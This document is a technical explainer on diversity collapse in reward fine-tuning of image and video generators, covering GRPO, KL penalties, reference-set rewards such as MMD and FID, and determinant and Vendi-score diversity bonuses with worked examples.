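# Diversity bonuses and set-level rewards in the fine-tuning of image generators

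## Why reward fine-tuning makes an image generator repeat itself

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. Each run starts from fresh random noise, so one prompt can give a different picture every time. After the main training on captioned images, developers often add a second stage called reward fine-tuning. They have the generator produce pictures, score them with an automatic judge, and adjust the generator so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. The generator before this stage is called the base model. Reward fine-tuning usually raises the scores but tends to reduce variety among images of the same prompt, sometimes so much that ten runs give much the same face in much the same pose. Researchers call this loss of variety diversity collapse.

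Diversity bonuses and set-level rewards are meant to prevent the loss of diversity by changing the reward. The trainer generates several images from one prompt and rewards the model for how much they differ, or for what they cover as a set.

*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a portrait prompt and a living-room prompt. After fine-tuning, the samples for each prompt look alike, whereas a better model would still vary the sitter's identity and pose, or the room's layout and furnishing. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says the problem is worst in digital art, advertising and game design, where novelty is a large part of what people want from a generator.

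### From noise to a picture

Two designs dominate image generation. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real images in small steps until only noise remains, and fit a neural network to undo each step. Generation runs in the noise-removing direction. The sampler draws an image-sized array of pure Gaussian noise, z_T, computes a slightly cleaner version z_(T−1), and carries on down to the finished picture z_0. At each step the network supplies a best guess μ and the sampler adds a little fresh noise of preset size σ_t:

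z_(t−1) = μ(z_t, t, prompt) + σ_t · ε, with ε drawn from a standard Gaussian

Engineers train a flow model on blends of a real image and pure noise, in proportions 1 − t and t, to predict the direction that leads from the image to the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0. The usual procedure adds no further randomness, so the starting noise, which is determined by a number called the seed, settles the whole image.

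That is a problem for reward fine-tuning, which works by trying things out. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by adding noise at every step and correcting the network's direction to compensate, which keeps the distribution of half-finished images at each noise level unchanged. The model draws from the same range of pictures as before, but by a random path.

Randomness at each step also makes the probabilities tractable. Nobody can readily compute how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given finished picture, whereas a single step is just a Gaussian with a known centre and width. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. At each decision the situation consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The decision itself is the choice of the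 next, slightly cleaner image. A reward arrives only when the picture is finished, and the update pushes the network's parameters in this direction:

sum over steps of ∇ log p(z_(t−1) | z_t, prompt) × r(z_0, prompt)

Here r is the quality reward, the score of a single finished image, and ∇ log p is the parameter change that makes a given step more likely. So a good score reinforces every step that produced the image.

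It reinforces all the steps equally. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, consider this a defect because early steps determine the overall structure and late ones refine detail. When a picture scores well for its skin texture, training also reinforces the early steps that happened to set its camera angle. In the measurements reported in *DiverseGRPO*, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

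### What a reward model scores

The quality reward usually comes from a second neural network. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built PickScore, which several of the studies discussed here use. They ran a web application in which a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked the better one or declared a tie. They trained a network on 583,747 of these judgments. It converts the prompt and the image into embeddings (vectors that represent their content) and multiplies the two to get a single score. Training adjusts the network so that the gap between two images' scores predicts which one users choose. On choices not used in training, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who did not know what the user had in mind and 56.8% for random guessing.

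PickScore scores each image against its prompt without using the generator's other images, so a portrait gets the same score whether it is the first of its kind or the hundredth.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, turns such scores into a training signal. In the generic loop from *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trainer takes a prompt, draws G samples of starting noise, generates G images and scores each one. These images form a group, and each is a sibling of the others. The trainer then computes an advantage for image i:

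A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)

An image whose reward is above the group's average has a positive advantage, so the update makes its denoising steps more likely. The update makes the steps of below-average images less likely. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any one step.

When nothing else in a group spreads the scores, dividing by the standard deviation makes a tiny preference for one view affect training as strongly as a large one. For example, if two side views score 1.0 and two front views score 0.9, the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the side views get an advantage of +1 and the front views get −1. If the front views score 0.999 instead, the advantages are still +1 and −1.

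To keep the generator from drifting too far, trainers commonly add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the base model. The full objective is

J = average of r − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the distribution of images from the model in training, π_base is that of the base model, KL is a standard measure of how far the first departs from the second, and β is the price per unit. For the Gaussian steps of a flow model the charge is easy to compute: it is the squared gap between the two models' predicted centres, divided by twice the variance of the noise.

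### How one mode crowds out the rest

Call a recognisably distinct kind of image that fits the prompt a mode: a side view, say, as against a front view. The *DiverseGRPO* analysis by Liu and colleagues writes the generator's output as a mixture of modes, where mode k has share w_k and average reward r̄_k. The expected reward is then the sum of w_k · r̄_k, and maximising it moves the shares according to

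dw_k/dt = w_k · (r̄_k − average reward over all modes)

The modes' shares follow the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. A mode with above-average reward gains share, which raises the average, and modes that were above the average fall below it. For any two modes, the logarithm of the ratio of their shares changes at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so the ratio grows exponentially. The top-scoring mode eventually ends up with everything, and a smaller gap in reward only makes this take longer.

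Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim: collapse can happen even between outcomes with equal rewards. They assume that training follows the plain gradient of the expected reward, with one adjustable number per outcome. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i its reward minus the current average, they find

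d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The replicator equation lacks those extra factors of p, which give a common outcome a bigger push than a rare one of the same quality. This effect appears only when there is also a worse outcome, because if all rewards are equal, every a is zero and the probabilities don't change. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% and rewards 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the first two each have a = 0.2, and their pushes are 0.10 and 0.06. The more common of these two equally good outcomes keeps increasing its lead as long as the bad one has any probability.

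Sinha and colleagues also ran a small grid experiment in which an agent could reach one of two equally rewarded endpoints by 35 paths and the other by 7. The agent found both early in training, but nearly all samples ended up at the endpoint with more paths, even with an entropy term, which adds a reward for random behaviour. Their other tests used reasoning puzzles and molecule design, so the evidence for images is indirect, though *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) discusses the same rich-get-richer account in relation to image generation. Neither equation is a reliable guide to rates, because both treat the shares as separately adjustable, whereas a real network uses the same weights for every mode.

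An entropy term is the standard way to keep a learning system from settling too soon, but it doesn't work for flow models because fine-tuning can't change the entropy of each denoising step. Tan and colleagues prove that this entropy depends only on the preset noise and the number of dimensions. Fine-tuning moves the mean μ of each step but not its spread. In their training runs, the step-level entropy stayed flat while the images became less varied, both in pixels and in the reward model's feature space. Adding more noise to each step doesn't solve the problem either. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments of Liu and colleagues, too much noise degraded the images until the reward dropped to zero and training failed.

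### Where the KL penalty stops the narrowing

The replicator equation describes the path of training without a penalty. With one, it is possible to work out where training should end. Write π(x) for the probability of image x and ask which π maximises J, given that the probabilities must add up to one. At the maximum, no shift of probability from one image to another can help, so the derivative of J must be the same for every image:

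r(x) − β · log(π(x) / π_base(x)) − β = constant

Rearranging and taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(x) is proportional to π_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Reward fine-tuning multiplies each image's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the image's reward. As β approaches 0, the factor for the best image becomes far larger than all others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the distribution then shrinks to one point, provided a single image has the highest reward.

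Suppose the base model produces two modes equally often, side views with reward 1.0 and front views with reward 0.9. If we ignore differences within each mode, the ratio of side views to front views at the optimum is exp(0.1/β). The table is calculated from this formula, and its last column gives the chance that a group of eight images contains at least one front view.

| β | Side views | Front views | Chance of a front view among eight |
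|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 5% |

If two kinds of image differ in reward by 0.1, the model mildly prefers the higher-scoring kind at β = 0.1 but almost never produces the other at β = 0.02. Only the gap divided by β matters, so a value of β that is safe with one reward model may be too small for another that scores on a wider scale. GRPO also divides the scores by their spread within the group. As the images in a group grow more alike and their scores converge, this division magnifies the remaining differences, and the same β restrains the model less.

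Solving the replicator equation from the base model's shares gives w_k proportional to its starting value times exp(r̄_k · t). This is the penalised optimum with t in place of 1/β, so in theory, stopping the unpenalised training early has the same effect as a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues report in *Flow-GRPO* that the two are not equivalent in practice.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when β is positive, the optimum gives some probability to every option the base model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is true in the strict sense, but a mode can keep some probability and still rarely appear. A mode with a 0.7% share is missing from about 19 in 20 groups of eight images, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who asks for eight pictures. Rare modes are also a problem during training. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*,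 Liu and colleagues point out that the penalty's corrective push comes only from images the current model samples. Once a mode stops appearing in those samples, nothing in the update brings it back.

Another limit is that the penalty can only preserve variety the base model had. If the base model's output lacks variety, a fine-tuned model that matches it perfectly will lack variety too. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) treats diversity collapse as a problem that pretrained flow models have before any reward fine-tuning. It reports more varied output from two such models, QwenImage and Sana-1.5, with only a marginal change in how well the images match the text.

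### Rewards that depend on more than one image

Per-image scores also make collapse hard to notice. When Liu and colleagues trained with PickScore and no KL penalty in *Flow-GRPO*, the outputs converged on a single style and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Yet all five per-image measures on a separate set of test prompts went up, including an aesthetics score that rose from 5.39 to 6.15. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where the collapsed outputs are good individually and the damage appears only in properties of the whole distribution.

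A sum of per-image scores cannot express a preference for variety. Suppose a pair with one front view and one side view should score higher than two front views or two side views. If a pair's score is the sum of two separate image scores, the mixed pair outscores two front views only if the side view scores higher than the front view, and it outscores two side views only if the reverse is true, so it cannot outscore both.

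A diversity bonus gets out of this by making an image's reward depend on its siblings. It is a reward term that rises when an image differs from the others in its group:

total reward of image i = r_i + λ · (how much image i differs from its siblings)

The weight λ sets how much quality the trainer will trade for difference. Methods measure difference in different ways, but a simple version shows the effect on the two modes above. Let the bonus be the fraction of siblings that show the other view, and let w be the share of side views. In a large group, a side view then earns 1.0 + λ(1 − w) and a front view earns 0.9 + λw. The two rewards are equal when w = 0.5 + 0.05/λ. By this calculation, training settles at 75% side views with λ = 0.2 and at 55% with λ = 1. If the share of side views rises above that level, front views earn more and the share falls back. With λ at 0.1 or less, the bonus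 is too small to stop side views from reaching 100%. Unlike the KL penalty, the bonus does not depend on the base model's shares, so it could in principle restore a mode that the base model rarely produced, but the model must still generate that mode occasionally for the bonus to reward it.

A set-level reward scores the group jointly, as a function F(x1, ..., xG), and can reward properties other than difference. F could count how many named viewpoints appear among the images, in which case three front views and one side view score the same as two of each. It could be highest when a quarter of the images are side views. Or it could measure how closely the group resembles a collection of real pictures. Researchers have long evaluated generators this way with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares the average and spread of image features in a generated set with those of a real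 set. Kirstain and colleagues contrast FID, which scores sets, with PickScore, which scores individual images, and add that FID doesn't take the prompts into account.

Diversity bonuses and set-level rewards overlap, since adding up the bonuses of all the images in a group gives a score for the set. But a bonus applies to a single image, so GRPO can use it directly, while a set-level reward F applies to the whole group. If the trainer assigns the value of F to all G images, each image's reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The trainer therefore needs a way to divide F among the images according to how much each contributed.

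### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

"Diverse" can mean that a model gives many different pictures for one prompt, or that its pictures for different prompts differ from each other. Diversity collapse is the loss of the first kind of diversity. A generator that always returns the same cat for "a cat" and the same harbour for "a harbour" has collapsed, even though its pictures may vary widely across prompts. Any measure that pools images from many prompts can therefore miss the collapse. For example, the variance of the pooled images' embeddings is the sum of the average variance within prompts and the variance between the prompts' averages. With a long list of unrelated prompts, the second part can stay large after the first has fallen to zero.

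The collapsed *Flow-GRPO* model had lost two kinds of variety. Different seeds produced similar images for the same prompt, and images for different prompts shared a style. A GRPO group contains images for only one prompt, so a diversity bonus computed within the group acts on the similarity between seeds. The bonus can make images of a cat differ in pose and setting, but it doesn't compare them with images of a harbour, so a style common to both can survive as long as the images within each group differ in other ways.

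## Scoring a set of images against a reference collection

A diversity bonus rewards any difference its measure detects. The bonus alone therefore doesn't favor a portrait with a different pose over one with a third eye. One remedy is to collect images that already show the wanted variety and reward a generated set for resembling that collection as a whole.

Miao, Wang and colleagues built an early reward of this sort in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave each class or prompt its own set of reference images, usually 50. For ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into 1,000 classes, they picked the references at random from the class's training images. For portraits they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, and balanced the references on one attribute at a time, for example 25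 faces with glasses and 25 without. The generator makes a small group of images, five in the ImageNet runs, and the reward measures how far the group as a whole is from the reference set.

### Comparing five images with fifty

A vision network first turns every image into an embedding. For ImageNet the network is Inception, an older image classifier, and for text prompts it is CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions. The first of the two main rewards uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a standard way to estimate the distance between two distributions from samples. It needs a similarity score K for any two embeddings. With g for generated images and r for references, the set's reward is

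F = 2 · average K(g, r) − average K(g, g′) − average K(r, r′)

The first term rises as the generated images become more similar to the references. The second penalizes similarity among the generated images, so it is itself a diversity bonus. The third depends only on the references and stays constant. The last two averages exclude each image's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate unbiased. The estimate from a single group of five images is noisy, but the noise averages out over many groups.

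In the earlier example of side and front views, K can be set to 1 for two images with the same view and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the generated images and a share q of the references are side views, the average value of F is −2(p − q)², which is highest when p equals q. A collection with 25% side views therefore trains the model to produce 25% side views, whereas a plain bonus for difference pushes it towards an even split.

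The second reward is an estimate of mutual information, meaning how much the references reveal about the generated images. Miao and colleagues treat all the embeddings as jointly Gaussian, with the similarity scores as covariances, and arrive at

F = ln(det C_g / det C_gr)

where C_g is the table of similarities among the generated images and C_gr the table for generated and reference images together. A determinant shrinks towards zero as the images in its table become alike, so near-duplicates among the generated images lower the top of the fraction. Closeness to the references shrinks the bottom, which raises F. With one generated image and one reference of similarity k, F is −ln(1 − k²), or 0.29 at k = 0.5 and 1.66 at k = 0.9.

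### From the set's score to the gradient

Miao and colleagues give each image a leave-one-out credit, which is the set's score minus the score without that image. This credit replaces r in the policy gradient described earlier. They use no separate quality reward. In principle, comparing the set with the references also rewards quality, because a smeared or distorted image resembles none of them.

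The table shows the credits the MMD reward gives in the example, where the references are split evenly between side and front views. The overhead view represents variety that the references lack.

| Group of five | Each side view | Each front view | Overhead view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 side, 1 front | −0.10 | +0.40 | |
| 4 side, 1 overhead | −0.05 | | +0.20 |
| 2 side, 2 front, 1 overhead | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.07 |

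In a crowded group, an overhead view receives half the reward that the missing front view would, because it reduces the crowding. Once the group contains both wanted views, the overhead view loses credit. The reward can therefore encourage unwanted variety early in training, but it stops doing so as the set approaches the target.

Miao and colleagues require a score that never falls when an image is added to the set, and they state that both of their rewards meet this requirement. The negative entries show that the MMD reward does not, since adding a fifth image of an overcrowded view lowers it. This probably does little harm in practice, because a policy gradient can use negative rewards as well as positive ones.

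### Results on object classes

Before training anything, Miao and colleagues tested whether the rewards gave higher scores to more varied sets. They generated 100,000 ImageNet pictures in batches of ten from the same class, scored all 252 ways of choosing five from each batch, and kept the highest-scoring five. They judged the result by recall, the share of real images that lie close to some generated image, and precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones. Compared with a random choice, choosing by MMD raised recall from 40.2% to 47.7% and lowered precision from 85.8% to 83.3%. Choosing the lowest-scoring five cut recall to 27.7%.

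They then fine-tuned an ImageNet model on 100 classes. The model has a guidance scale, a setting that makes it follow the class label more strongly at the expense of variety. These are the results with the MMD reward:

| Guidance scale | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 49.3% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
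| 2 | 46.0% | 49.3% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 59.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |

The top row is doubtful because its recall and precision after training match those of the selection test to two decimal places, although the two experiments used different images. The recall for the mutual-information reward matches in the same way. Miao and colleagues don't explain this. The other rows don't have this problem.

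Lowering the guidance scale also increases this model's variety, so the relevant comparison is with the original model at lower guidance. The fine-tuned model at scale 3 has higher recall and precision than the original at scale 2, which means that training did more than reproduce the effect of lower guidance. However, the original has the better (lower) FID, at 21.19 compared with 22.08 for the fine-tuned model.

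The supplement to *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* adds recall itself as a third reward. At scale 3, it raised recall to only 45.2%, less than the MMD reward did, probably because each reference counts only as covered or not covered, which makes recall a coarse signal with five generated images. With the MMD reward, groups of two or three images gave worse results than groups of five, and larger groups brought no improvement. Five references were too few, while thirty or more gave reasonable results.

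### Results on faces

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the prompt "a headshot of a person". They generated 200 faces, used CLIP to classify whether each showed a given attribute, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting split and an even one. The original model scored 0.343 on gender (a split of about 89% to 11%), 0.578 on youth (about 97% to 3%) and 0.375 on glasses (about 90% to 10%). After fine-tuning with either reward, all six reported attributes scored 0.001 or less, which is no more uneven than 52% to 48%.

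That is a large change, but the table can't be used to rank the methods. If each face counts as either having an attribute or lacking it, a sample of 200 faces from a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.0025 on average by chance. The gaps between the MMD reward, the mutual-information reward and ITI-GEN, a method that learns inclusive prompts, are all smaller than this. CLIP also supplied the embeddings for the reward, so scores based on CLIP are not a held-out measure.

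The reference set for glasses was balanced only for glasses, and the mix of ages, poses and lighting was left as it was in the chosen celebrity photographs. The reward also pulls the model towards that mix, to the extent that CLIP's embedding captures it.

### Why FID needs so many images

Fifty references per prompt can describe a binary attribute fairly well, but they are a thin sample of everything a class of photographs contains. FID compares much larger collections, each summarised by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its Inception embeddings:

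FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A generator that always returns the average image would match the mean but still be penalized because its images don't vary.

An Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers, so its covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated matrix has zero variance in some directions, however varied the generator is. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, note that a reliable estimate takes far more images. When they trained a generator directly on the FID of each batch of 1,024 images, its FID on a full-sized sample worsened from 3.31 to 3.84. When they kept running averages of the statistics across many batches,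 the full-sample FID fell to 0.81.

Small samples also bias the score. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) explains that the size of this bias depends on the generator as well as the number of images, so even a comparison at equal sample sizes can mislead. To correct for this, *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates linearly to an infinite sample. The bias does not vanish at the customary 50,000 images. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026), the ordinary estimate can have a large bias whenever the sample is much smaller than the square of the embedding's number of dimensions (about 4.2 million for Inception).

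### Swapping one image in a hundred

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, wanted FID as a reward for reinforcement learning. Generating 50,000 images for every score would cost far too much, and a single score for all of them would say nothing about which ones helped. Their subset-replace strategy works on a stored set instead:

1. The current model generates 5,000 images, with equal numbers from each ImageNet class.
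2. The trainer removes 50 of them at random and puts in 50 new images of the same classes.
3. It computes the FID between the altered set and 5,000 real images. The reward for the 50 newcomers is minus that number.
4. It repeats this for other groups of 50 and standardises the rewards across them to get each group's advantage.
5. Every ten training steps, the current model generates a fresh stored set.

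Li and colleagues call the stored set the "reference set", but it consists of generated images, and the target is the real collection. FID computed on only 5,000 images is badly biased. In their measurements before fine-tuning, the same model scored 8.86 on 50,000 images and 14.54 on 5,000. But any two altered sets share at least 4,900 of their 5,000 images, so most of the bias is common to both, and subtracting the average reward removes that shared part.

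All 50 new images get the same advantage, so a poor image in a good group still gets reinforced. The trainer reduces this problem by learning only from the top quarter of samples. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) scores each image separately by estimating its first-order effect on FID.

Swapping 1% of a set changes its FID only slightly, so the signal may be hard to distinguish from chance. Li and colleagues report that random variation in the score within a training step is only a fraction of a percent, but they don't report how much the score differs between good and bad groups. The fact that training worked is better evidence that the signal stands out from chance. Groups of 50 did better than groups of 100 or 200. A stored set of 5,000 did better than one of 2,500, and a set of 7,500 did worse than either, which Li and colleagues attribute to instability.

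### Results on SiT and EDM2

Li and colleagues fine-tuned SiT-XL/2, a flow model for ImageNet classes, for 450 steps with no KL penalty, and its FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. For comparison, they trained the same model on ImageReward, a per-image preference score, until the reward levelled off. This second version of the model collapsed to near-identical pictures with rainbow patterns, and its FID rose to 34.26.

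FID can fall because images are sharper, because they are more varied, or because of quirks in the Inception network. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed the last of these with a noise pattern that visibly spoils images but lowers a model's FID from 3.31 to 2.56. SiT's improvement doesn't look like that kind of artefact, because the same distance computed with DINOv2, which the reward didn't use, also fell, from 230 to 165.

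The evidence for greater variety is weaker. Precision rose from 0.698 to 0.729, but recall fell from 0.753 to 0.726. Coverage, the share of real images with a generated image in their immediate neighbourhood, rose from 0.870 to 0.895. Li and colleagues conclude that diversity is well preserved, which is a fair reading but a weaker claim than that it increased. These measures and the reward both pool all the classes, and the reward's stored set holds only five images per class, so both could miss a collapse within a class.

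The FID of 5.77 is also the lowest point on an uneven curve. FID was 6.56 after 50 steps, 7.12 after 100, 5.77 after 450 and 6.04 after 500. The gain also depends on the sampler. Training has to use the noisy path described earlier, and the improvement largely disappeared when Li and colleagues switched to the deterministic sampler that people normally use. Guidance can also lower FID without reward training. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SiT-XL/2 has an FID of 2.12 with guidance and no reward training.

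To avoid the sampler problem, Li and colleagues tried a second use of the reward on EDM2, another family of ImageNet models. They averaged the parameters of eight checkpoints saved during EDM2's original training, and a small network proposed the weights for the average. These weights supply the randomness that reinforcement learning needs, so the merged model can generate images deterministically. FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52 on the smallest model and from 2.57 to 2.52 on the next. A small gain is unsurprising because the baselines already used weights from an extensive grid search. The method also adjusts only eight numbers, so it can't add much to the generator that its checkpoints don't already contain.

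### Choosing the target

A reward based on a reference collection peaks when the generated set matches the target, and further spread lowers it. This is why Li and colleagues could set the KL penalty to zero and Miao and colleagues could leave out the quality reward. A reference-free bonus keeps increasing as sibling images move further apart, and only its weight λ and the quality reward limit this spread. Some methods use both kinds of reward. *Object Fidelity Diffusion for Remote Sensing Image Generation* (2025), for example, combines each image's average distance to its 50 nearest generated neighbours with a measure of closeness to real images.

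The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference collection. An even split between men and women might suit "a headshot of a person", but random photographs of programmers would teach the model the imbalance of the profession, or of whoever gets photographed. The reward favors matching the chosen collection in either case. Once the generated set is close to the collection, adding variety that the collection lacks does not increase the reward, so training pulls the model back from good new compositions.

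The model also picks up features of the reference collection that nobody meant to choose. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image model towards 60,000 pictures made by GPT-4o, and it took on their stylised look. They used direct gradient descent on the distance to the reference collection rather than reinforcement learning, but the target was of the same kind.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, specified target proportions instead of using reference images. For each prompt they generated 16 pictures of people, sorted them into four skin tones with a classifier, and penalised the distance from an equal split. On portraits of 100 occupations, this distance fell from 0.556 to 0.453, where 0 is perfectly even and 0.866 means that everyone has the same skin tone. The ImageReward score also fell, from 0.273 to 0.093 across their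 test prompts, because the skin-tone reward does not measure image quality. Training on skin tone, preference and the presence of the requested objects together raised the ImageReward score to 0.701 and kept most of the gain in balance. Stated proportions make the choice of target explicit, but they cover only the attributes that someone lists and a classifier can recognise. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) also works from a list, but rewards a set of images for covering each entry.

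The need for a target also limits where these methods apply. Miao and colleagues had 50 photographs for each of 100 classes and for one portrait prompt. Li and colleagues relied on ImageNet's labels, and they list open-ended text prompts as an unsolved case because it is unclear how to build a representative set without classes. For prompts that nobody has collected pictures for, such as an otter repairing a clock, the trainer has to compare the generated images with each other instead.

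## Determinant and Vendi-score rewards: DPP-guided video generation and DRAGON

Without a reference collection, the reward has to come from the similarities among the n images generated from one prompt. The trainer computes an embedding for each image and compares every pair, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles. The results form an n × n matrix K with 1s along its diagonal. The similarities depend on which network supplies the embeddings. The trainer then has to reduce K to a single number, and four common ways of doing this can rank the same two sets of images differently.

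### From a similarity table to one number

The distance between two images with similarity k is defined here as 1 − k. Mean pairwise distance is the average over all pairs. Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from each image to the closest other image.

The third measure is the determinant of K. It comes from determinantal point processes (DPPs), probability models for drawing varied subsets from a larger collection. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag, 2025) defines a DPP as drawing a subset with probability proportional to the determinant of that subset's similarity table. With cosine similarities, the determinant equals the squared volume of the solid whose edges are the embeddings. For two images with similarity k, it is 1 − k², the squared area of a parallelogram, which falls to zero as the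 embeddings approach the same direction. A third image adds volume only to the extent that its embedding points out of the plane of the first two. Trainers usually take the logarithm, so that the effect of adding an image is a difference between two scores.

The fourth measure, the Vendi score, uses the eigenvalues e_1, ..., e_n of K/n, which are never negative and always add up to 1. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, define it as the exponential of their entropy:

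Vendi = exp(−(e_1 · ln e_1 + ... + e_n · ln e_n))

The result is an effective number of distinct images. It is 1 when all n images are identical and n when no two have anything in common. If the images fall into modes, with similarity 1 inside a mode and 0 between modes, each nonzero eigenvalue is the fraction of images in one mode. Four side views and four front views score 2.0, while seven side views and one front view score 1.46.

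### Equal average distance, unequal variety

The table shows the measures for sets of four images. The log det(K + I) column uses a softened determinant, in which the trainer adds 1 to every diagonal entry of K before taking the determinant.

| Set of four images | Mean distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Determinant | log det(K + I) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
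| Two pairs of duplicates, similarity 0 across pairs | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| One pair of duplicates, two unrelated images | 0.833 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.48 | 2.83 |
| Every similarity 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.59 | 2.63 | 3.46 |
| Four unrelated images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.77 | 4.00 |

For the two pairs of duplicates, K has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the determinant, which is their product, is 0. Dividing the eigenvalues by four gives 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, whose entropy is ln 2, so the Vendi score is 2. When every similarity is 1/3, the eigenvalues are 2, 2/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The determinant is then 16/27, or 0.59, and the Vendi score is the square root of 12, or 3.46. Yet both sets have a mean distance of 0.667, because four distances of 1 and two of 0 have the same average as six distances of 2/3.

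This is a general weakness of mean distance. With cosine similarity, mean distance equals n/(n − 1) · (1 − |m|²), where m is the average of the embeddings, so for a given n it depends only on the length of m. Two tight clusters far apart can shorten m as much as an even spread does. A portrait generator trained on such a bonus could therefore end up producing only two faces. Mean distance even ranks the set with one duplicate pair above the set of four moderately different images, while every other measure that can tell these two sets apart ranks them the other way round.

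A bonus for nearest-neighbour distance would separate the duplicates, but it discourages all repetition. It gives 0 to eight images that show four modes twice each, the same as to eight copies of one image, whereas the Vendi score of the first set is 4. The bonus also does not depend on how far apart the clusters are.

The plain determinant is 0 for every set that contains an exact duplicate, and its logarithm is then minus infinity, so it does not reward a change from four identical images to two identical pairs. The logarithm is also much steeper for near-duplicates. For a pair of images with similarity k, a small decrease in k raises log det by about 1.3 times that decrease when k is 0.5, and by about 100 times when k is 0.99. Training on it would mostly separate the closest pair. The logarithm of the Vendi score also favors separating near-duplicates, but more mildly, with factors of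 0.5 and 2.6 at the same two similarities. For the softened determinant, the factors are 0.3 and 0.7.

Any of these numbers describes the whole set, so a trainer who uses GRPO must still divide it among the images.

### A determinant reward for rewriting prompts

Kazimi and colleagues apply the determinant to video generators, which tend to return the same kind of scene and camera work when given the same prompt repeatedly. Their method, DPP-GRPO, leaves the video generator unchanged and trains a language model, Qwen2-7b-Instruct, to turn the user's prompt into a series of more specific prompts. The generator then makes one video from each. This approach avoids generating videos during reinforcement learning and works with closed systems such as Google's Veo 3. Text is also a convenient way to control camera movement and layout.

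The training data contain about 3,000 base prompts with ten rewrites each. One language-model agent proposed the rewrites, and another judged the videos they led to and kept only those that were varied and faithful to the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the curated rewrites of a prompt serve as a reference set R. The trainer computes K from text embeddings and gives a new rewrite p the amount it adds:

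gain(p) = log det(K_(R and p) + I) − log det(K_R + I)

A rewrite with nothing in common with the references gains ln 2, or 0.69. A copy of a reference that is unrelated to the others gains 0.41, and if R already contains that reference twice, another copy gains 0.29. The gain shrinks with each copy, but the first copy still gets more than half of the maximum.

On its own, this gain would be highest for a rewrite on an unrelated subject. Kazimi and colleagues therefore add a relevance score, which multiplies the rewrite's similarity to the user's prompt by its average similarity to the references. The total reward is λ times the gain plus a second weight times the relevance score, with both weights set to 0.5. Similarity to the references lowers the gain and raises the relevance score. For example, suppose R holds five rewrites with similarity 0.7 to each other. A copy of one of them, with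 similarity 0.8 to the user's prompt, gets a total reward of 0.45. A new rewrite equally close to the prompt, with similarity 0.7 to all five references, gets 0.48. An off-topic rewrite, with similarity 0.2 to the prompt and all five references, gets 0.36. This is the intended order, though the copy scores only slightly below the new rewrite.

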